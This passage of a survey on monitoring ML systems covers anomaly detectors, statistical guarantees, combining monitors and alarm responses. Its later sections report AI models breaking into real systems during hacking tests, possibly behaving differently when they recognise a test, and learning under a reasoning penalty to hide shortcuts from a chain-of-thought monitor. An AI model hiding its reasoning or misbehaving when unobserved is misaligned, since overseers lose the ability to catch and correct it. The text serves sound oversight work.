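Regular re-fitting can also hide a growing attack. Suppose the operator resets the threshold every day to flag the most unusual 1% of recent traffic. If an attack grows to 2% of traffic, the detector can flag at most half of it, and the number of alarms stays the same. Similarly, on a day with few alerts, the public health reviewers could not tell whether all was well or the thresholds were wrong.

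A partial safeguard is to keep an old set of normal cases and known hazards and score it again after every re-fit. If the known hazards now score as normal, the new reference data probably include cases that should have been excluded.

### What planted cases and guarantees recover

Operators can recover some of the missing evidence by hiring people to attack the system, mixing the attacks into ordinary traffic and counting how many the monitor flags. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* did this with attacks that an outside team had recorded against an earlier system. At a setting that flagged 5% of harmless validation sessions, the new monitor cut the estimated share of attacks that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had received no feedback from the new monitor, so the result does not show how well it would work once they adapted to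 it.

A detection rate measured on planted hazards applies to hazards like them, and small differences can matter. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested monitors that read a model's activations. On familiar kinds of prompt, the monitors separated harmful from harmless with an AUROC of at least 0.998. On reworded prompts, one monitor caught 23% of the harmful ones and another caught 31%, at a false alarm rate of about 4.5%. Without any monitor, the models refused 32% of the harmful reworded prompts.

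Detectors trained on one benchmark can also fail on another. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on synthetic agent sessions and tested them on recorded sessions from a second benchmark, where their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52. One of the same designs reached 0.996 when it was both trained and tested on the second benchmark. A language model that was given written instructions and trained on neither benchmark reached 0.930, but at an attack rate of 2%, more than 90% of its alerts would be false.

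Statistical guarantees are another way to get a detection rate, and they need no labelled hazards. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses a clean sample with only known categories and an unlabelled sample that also contains "aliens" (cases from new categories). The operator has to know α, the share of aliens in the unlabelled sample, or an upper limit on it.

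Let F₀(t), F_a(t) and F_m(t) be the shares of clean, alien and mixed cases that score at or below t. The mixed sample combines the other two, so

F_m(t) = (1 − α)F₀(t) + αF_a(t)

and therefore

F_a(t) = [F_m(t) − (1 − α)F₀(t)] / α

Suppose α, the share of aliens among the mixed cases, is 10%, and 91% of the clean cases and 82.4% of the mixed cases score below some threshold. The share of aliens below it is (0.824 − 0.9 × 0.91)/0.1, or 5%. So the detector catches 95% of the aliens at a false alarm rate of 9%, and we can calculate this without knowing which of the mixed cases are aliens.

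Because both samples are finite, the estimate has some error. To guarantee with probability 1 − δ that the detection rate falls short of its target by at most ε, each sample needs more than

n = ½ ln[2/(1 − √(1 − δ))] · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

cases. With ε and δ both at 5% and α at 10%, this is about 315,000 cases. With one alien in 100,000, it is about 35 trillion, which the company in the example would take more than 9,000 years to collect.

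The formula overstates how much data the method needs in practice. In tests on artificial data with 10,000 cases in each sample and a target of 98%, the method caught an average of 97.5% of aliens when α was 10%, and 93.2% when it was 1%. On six standard datasets, the false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. The guarantee holds even for a poor detector, but a poor detector raises more false alarms. Overestimating α by one percentage point or less also raised the false alarm rate by between 1 and 33.6 percentage points.

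An operator may be able to reduce the data problem by collecting a mixed sample in which hazards are more common, for example from accounts already under suspicion. The resulting threshold remains valid for ordinary traffic, where hazards are rarer, as long as the same kinds of hazard occur there in the same proportions relative to one another. This condition is reasonable for the survey of freshwater insects that Liu and colleagues had in mind, where the detector does not affect which new species appear. They warn that it does not suit adversarial settings, because an attacker can switch to a different kind of hazard after the operator has set the threshold.

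## Combining anomaly detection with other monitors

An operator who wants to catch more than unusual inputs needs other monitors. An error predictor estimates whether an answer is wrong, usually from the model's confidence. A harm classifier learns from labelled examples of known harms. An internal-process detector looks for answers that the model reached in an unusual way. In a human audit, people check a random sample of cases, including those that raised no alarm.

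### Matching monitors to hazards

The table rates each monitor against five hazards, based on the evidence in earlier sections. The trojan ratings are for a trigger that looks ordinary, which is the harder case.

| Hazard | OOD detector | Error predictor | Harm classifier | Internal-process detector | Human audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel input | Good if the input is very different, poor if its features overlap with normal ones | Fair: models are often unsure, but can be confidently wrong | Poor: a new input need not be harmful, and a new harm may be missing from the training data | Fair: new inputs cause unusual processing, but so do harmless ones | Poor: a random sample seldom includes rare inputs |
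| Familiar error | Poor: the input looks normal | Good, except for confident errors | Poor: most errors are not a known harm | Poor: normal processing can give a wrong answer | Good if the auditor can find the right answer |
| Trojan | Poor: normal inputs contain the trigger too | Poor: training makes the model confident in the attacker's answer | Fair: it can catch the output if the harm is a known one | Promising, but untested on trojans that reuse normal skills | Poor: the sample may contain no attack |
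| Adversarial input | Poor: the attacker can lower the anomaly score as well | Poor: the attacker can raise the confidence | Fair: the output may be recognisably harmful, but attackers adapt | Unknown: adaptive tests are lacking | Poor for invisible changes, better if the output is plainly wrong |
| Common but harmful behaviour | Poor: the reference data contain it | Poor: the answer can be accurate and confident | Good if someone has labelled examples | Poor: the process is the usual one | Good: a random sample will include it |

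Human audit and anomaly detection complement each other because random sampling finds whatever is common. If a share π of cases is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n cases includes at least one is

1 − (1 − π)ⁿ

If 5% of an agent's runs involve cheating, an audit of 100 runs has a 99.4% chance of including a run with cheating, though the auditors still have to recognise it. If one run in 100,000 involves cheating, the chance is 0.1%.

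A designer can begin by listing the hazards that would do the most damage and choosing at least one monitor with a real chance of catching each. A fixed rule can catch some hazards without any statistics. For example, if a shop's agent must never issue a refund without an identity check, the payment system can refuse any refund that lacks one, even if the rest of the run looks normal.

### How much a second monitor adds

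Suppose that two monitors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of hazards, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

If each monitor misses 10%, this becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Relation between the misses | Correlation | Hazards missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1% |
| Partly shared | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Identical | 1 | 10% |

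The price is more false alarms. If either monitor can raise an alarm, and they flag shares a₁ and a₂ of normal cases, the combined false alarm rate is

a₁ + a₂ − P(both flag a normal case)

With 1% each and independent false alarms, the total is 1.99%, so staff have almost twice as many false alarms to check.

The operator could instead accept those extra alarms from the first monitor alone by lowering its threshold. If its scores follow bell curves like those in the earlier example of rare hazards, raising its false alarm rate from 1% to 1.99% cuts its misses from 10% to about 6.0%. Adding a second monitor cuts misses to 1% if its misses are independent of the first's, but only to 5.5% if they have a correlation of 0.5, and that small improvement over lowering the threshold may not justify the cost of building and running it.

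If the system instead raises an alarm only when both monitors flag a case, the false alarm rate falls to 0.01%, but the share of missed hazards rises to 19%. These figures assume that the monitors' mistakes are independent.

Misses can be correlated even if the monitors work in unrelated ways, because some hazards are hard for everyone. Suppose that each monitor misses 5% of one kind of hazard, which makes up 90% of the total, and 55% of another kind, which makes up the rest. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind, the share that gets past both is

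0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 3.3%

The rate of joint misses is more than three times the 1% expected if the monitors' misses were fully independent. For the harder kind of hazard alone, it is 30%. Designers should therefore measure joint misses separately for each kind of hazard. For example, the out-of-distribution (OOD) scores that Feng and colleagues added to a guard model barely helped it catch lies about tools.

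Attackers can also cause detectors to miss the same inputs. The images that Gursoy and Mansard made to evade TriScore also evaded other scores, which might have seemed like useful additional detectors in a test with ordinary anomalies.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Safety engineers combined monitors long before machine learning, and they have begun to adapt the practice to neural networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses road signs to distinguish three reasons a model may fail. A Chinese sign is outside the design conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training data may contain too few examples. The model may also fail to learn a sign that is in the training data, because engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall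 score.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, propose three monitors. The first checks whether the system is within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. The second checks whether the input resembles the training data. The third looks for signs that the model is getting the input wrong, which would put the input outside the model's scope.

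One classification sorts monitors by the data they use. A detector that uses a network's activations or outputs counts as a monitor of the model, even if its designers call it an out-of-distribution detector, because an unusual activation can come from an unusual input or from the network processing an ordinary input incorrectly. Under this classification, detectors based on Mahalanobis distance, energy or maximum softmax probability are all model monitors.

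Dario and colleagues tested the idea on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They built three simple monitors:

- The conditions monitor compares the aircraft's position and angle with a permitted approach path, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 4° to either side.
- The input monitor measures each picture's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flags the picture if any of the four is extreme compared with the training data.
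- The model monitor is a version of Outside-the-Box that uses only the activations from correct detections in training.

The researchers trained the network on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 others. It was wrong on 20.2% of the test pictures under a strict standard, which counted a detection as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true outlines was at least 70% of their combined area. The table shows the results as shares of the network's wrong and right answers.

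| Monitors in use | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Input | 20% | 19% |
| Model | 20% | 8% |
| Conditions and input | 37% | 34% |
| Conditions and model | 37% | 25% |
| Input and model | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another because the combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains. The monitors' misses were close to independent. Together, the three monitors missed 52% of the errors, while fully independent monitors with the same individual miss rates would have missed 49%.

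However, monitors that reject pictures at random also miss errors independently. A random monitor rejects equal shares of wrong and right answers, and the conditions and input monitors did little better. Adding the input monitor to the other two caught another 11% of the errors but rejected another 14% of the right answers. Independence is therefore useful only if each monitor also rejects wrong answers at a clearly higher rate than right ones.

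The conditions monitor is justified separately, because nobody has shown that the network is safe to use outside the permitted approach path. An engineer may want to reject the network's answer there even if it is right. The limits of the path are not always obvious in the data. More than a third of the 12,212 pictures in the original training set lay outside it, and the researchers had to remove them. The monitor also could not check for bad weather, because the dataset did not record it.

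The input monitor was meant to detect damaged pictures, so Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the test set at three strengths. The conditions monitor could not detect this damage because the aircraft's position had not changed.

| Damage | Network wrong | Errors caught by input monitor | Errors caught by model monitor | Errors caught by both together | Right answers rejected by both together |
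|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 32% | 100% | 12% | 100% | over 99% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Weak fog | 24% | 37% | 21% | 48% | 46% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 16% | 29% | 35% |

The input monitor caught every error on noisy pictures because it rejected nearly every noisy picture. This is sensible when the noise is strong, since the network is usually wrong. But when the noise was weak, the network was still right on 68% of the pictures, and the system discarded nearly all of those correct answers. Dario and colleagues accept this loss because they consider such noise rare in practice.

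With the medium frosted blur, the two monitors together rejected a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, which is worse than rejecting answers at random. This is probably because the blur barely changes the four properties that the input monitor measures. The monitor did very well on noise, so a designer who tested only with noise would have missed this failure.

The model monitor caught a smaller share of errors as the noise increased. Dario and colleagues suggest that it is sensitive to damage because it depends on the network's processing. They therefore recommend checking the operating conditions first, then the input, and using the model monitor only on inputs that pass both checks. Even so, they judge that the monitors reject too many good answers for safety-critical systems.

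### Checking that the expected features are present

A better model monitor could check whether the network has detected the information its task requires. In its guidance, the European aviation regulator asks engineers to monitor a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, propose a way to monitor the internal representation of a network that locates the four corners of a runway.

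The method works as follows:

1. Break the network's activations down into combinations of 512 simpler features, with at most eight active at once.
2. Measure how often each feature is active in pictures from four sources, two simulators and two satellite collections. A feature that is about equally common in all four probably tracks the runway. One that is common in only some of them probably tracks the style of the pictures.
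3. Check that the network's answers rely mostly on the runway features.
4. Train a small classifier to judge from the active features whether to trust an answer.

With aⱼ equal to 1 if feature j is active and 0 if it is not, the classifier's trust in the answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σⱼ βⱼaⱼ)), with b ≤ 0 and every βⱼ ≥ 0

The limits on b and βⱼ keep the classifier's trust in the network low by default and allow each active feature only to raise it. Suppose b is −3 and three features have weights of 2, 1.5 and 1. The trust is 0.82 if all three are active and 0.27 if only the first is.

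The classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 using only 34 of the 512 features, and the test in step 2 identified 78% of those as runway features. But the untrustworthy pictures in this experiment were crops that left out all four corners of the runway. The result shows that the monitor can detect when a picture has no complete runway, which is much easier than detecting when the network has put a corner in the wrong place. Valentin and colleagues call such pictures "out-of-model-scope". Guérin and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any input that the model gets wrong.

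Relying on the right features also does not guarantee accuracy. A pretrained network placed 82% of its weight on runway features and one trained from scratch placed 80%, which is not a meaningful difference. Yet the pretrained network had an average error of 4.4 pixels, compared with 7.4 for the network trained from scratch.

Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, which reacts to something unexpected, this monitor reacts when runway features are missing. It could therefore catch the network giving a confident answer without having seen a runway. It would probably be poor at catching trojans, because a trigger lowers the trust score only if it stops a runway feature from being active. A designer worried about both problems would need both types of detector.

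### What to do after an alarm

An alarm reduces harm only if the response to it is better than the answer it replaces. Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what the system does immediately, how staff judge how serious an alarm is, and how they correct its cause. The right correction depends on the cause. The same shift in the data can come from unexpectedly heavy fog, a loose camera mounting, or a software mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and retraining the model on foggy pictures would not fix a loose mounting.

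The simplest response is a fallback, such as handing control to a pilot or another instrument. With all three of Dario and colleagues' monitors, 10.5% of the pictures were errors that the monitors accepted, and 40.8% of the pictures would go to the fallback. If the fallback is wrong on a share f of those, the overall error rate is

0.105 + 0.408f

Without monitors it is 0.202. The monitors therefore reduce errors only if f is below about 24%, the network's own error rate on the rejected pictures. A fallback that handles two in five pictures also needs as much testing as the network itself.

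Another option is to wait for the aircraft's camera to take its next picture, which it soon does. Successive pictures are very similar, which is why Dario and colleagues kept all the pictures of a runway on the same side of their training split. A monitor that rejects one picture will therefore often reject the next. Five rejections in a row would have about a 1% chance if each picture had an independent 40.8% chance of rejection, but the similarity makes such runs more likely, so the system has to limit how long it waits.

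When there is time, a person can review the case. Operators can save reviewers' time by matching the response to the probability of a hazard. Suppose a wrong refund costs a shop $500, asking the customer for one more confirmation costs 5 cents, and having an employee check the case costs $5. If either step would prevent the loss, the confirmation is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong refund is above 0.01%, and the employee's check when it is above 1%. The shop can then set two thresholds on a single score, so that only the few highest-scoring cases reach a person.

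The response also depends on whether the harm can be undone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring of its models, which reviews activity without stopping it, from blocking interventions such as restricted computing environments, reviews of code changes and blocking classifiers. It also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. Later review may be enough for a bad code change that engineers can reverse, but the operator needs a check before the action to stop an agent from deleting the only copy of a file.

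### Monitors around frontier models

Developers of the most capable language models already combine monitors. Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's system for blocking help with weapons, in which classifiers that use little compute screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more. The system also combines probes of the model's activations with separate classifiers. The probes and classifiers may miss different attacks, because wording that misleads a classifier won't necessarily produce harmless-looking activations in the model being probed.

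A cascade saves computing power but cannot catch any hazard that the first stage misses. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, and the later stages have to remove the resulting false alarms.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a cascade on a much larger scale. In four incidents, Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A detector that compared their actions with those in other hacking tests might have found nothing odd, because breaking into systems was the task. The clearest sign of a problem was in the operating conditions.

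Anthropic found three of the incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which contained the fourth incident. Staff discovered this set only while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. The scan and review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

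Finding all four again is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of a high detection rate. Even if the four were a random sample, a method that catches only 47% of such incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. A better score also could not have fixed the original failure, because the search never reached the relevant transcripts. Operators need a list of every place their models run, and a way to check that a monitor covers each one.

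A monitor can also be missing for months without anyone noticing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. A missing classifier produces no alarms, so on a daily chart its absence looks the same as a period without misuse. One remedy is to send known harmful test cases through the live system every day and alert staff if the monitor fails to flag them.

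In a March review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about whether the alignment assessment, which tests for signs of unwanted goals or behaviour, was sensitive enough. The reviewers noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and warned that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. That would be a shared cause of failure for monitors. If a model recognises the test environment, every monitor tested there is given the same good behaviour, and adding more monitors does not help.

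METR reviewed Anthropic's next report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

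The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though METR states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change. An argument from limited capability gets weaker as models become more capable, so operators who depend on monitoring would need monitors good enough to replace that argument.

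### Training against a monitored signal

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that reasoning for signs of cheating. Developers may also want to penalise the model in training whenever such signs appear. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

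According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 went unmentioned. By the end there would be 126, and 46 of them would go unmentioned, about four times as many as at the start. Someone who tracked only the words in the reasoning would think the problem had shrunk by more than half.

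The run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. However, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's comparison with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change in the original run. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

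The same danger probably applies to other monitors. If developers train a model until a probe or harm classifier stops raising alarms, the model may have stopped misbehaving, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the monitor does not detect. Developers cannot tell which happened from the monitor's alarm rate alone. They can reduce the risk by keeping at least one monitor out of training and comparing its results with an audit of what the model did. When a monitor reveals a shortcut, they can also close the loophole in the task without training on the model's reasoning.

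Even without such training, a monitor that reads reasoning may work less well on some models than on others. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually able to control what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist. This is another reason to retest monitors after changing models.
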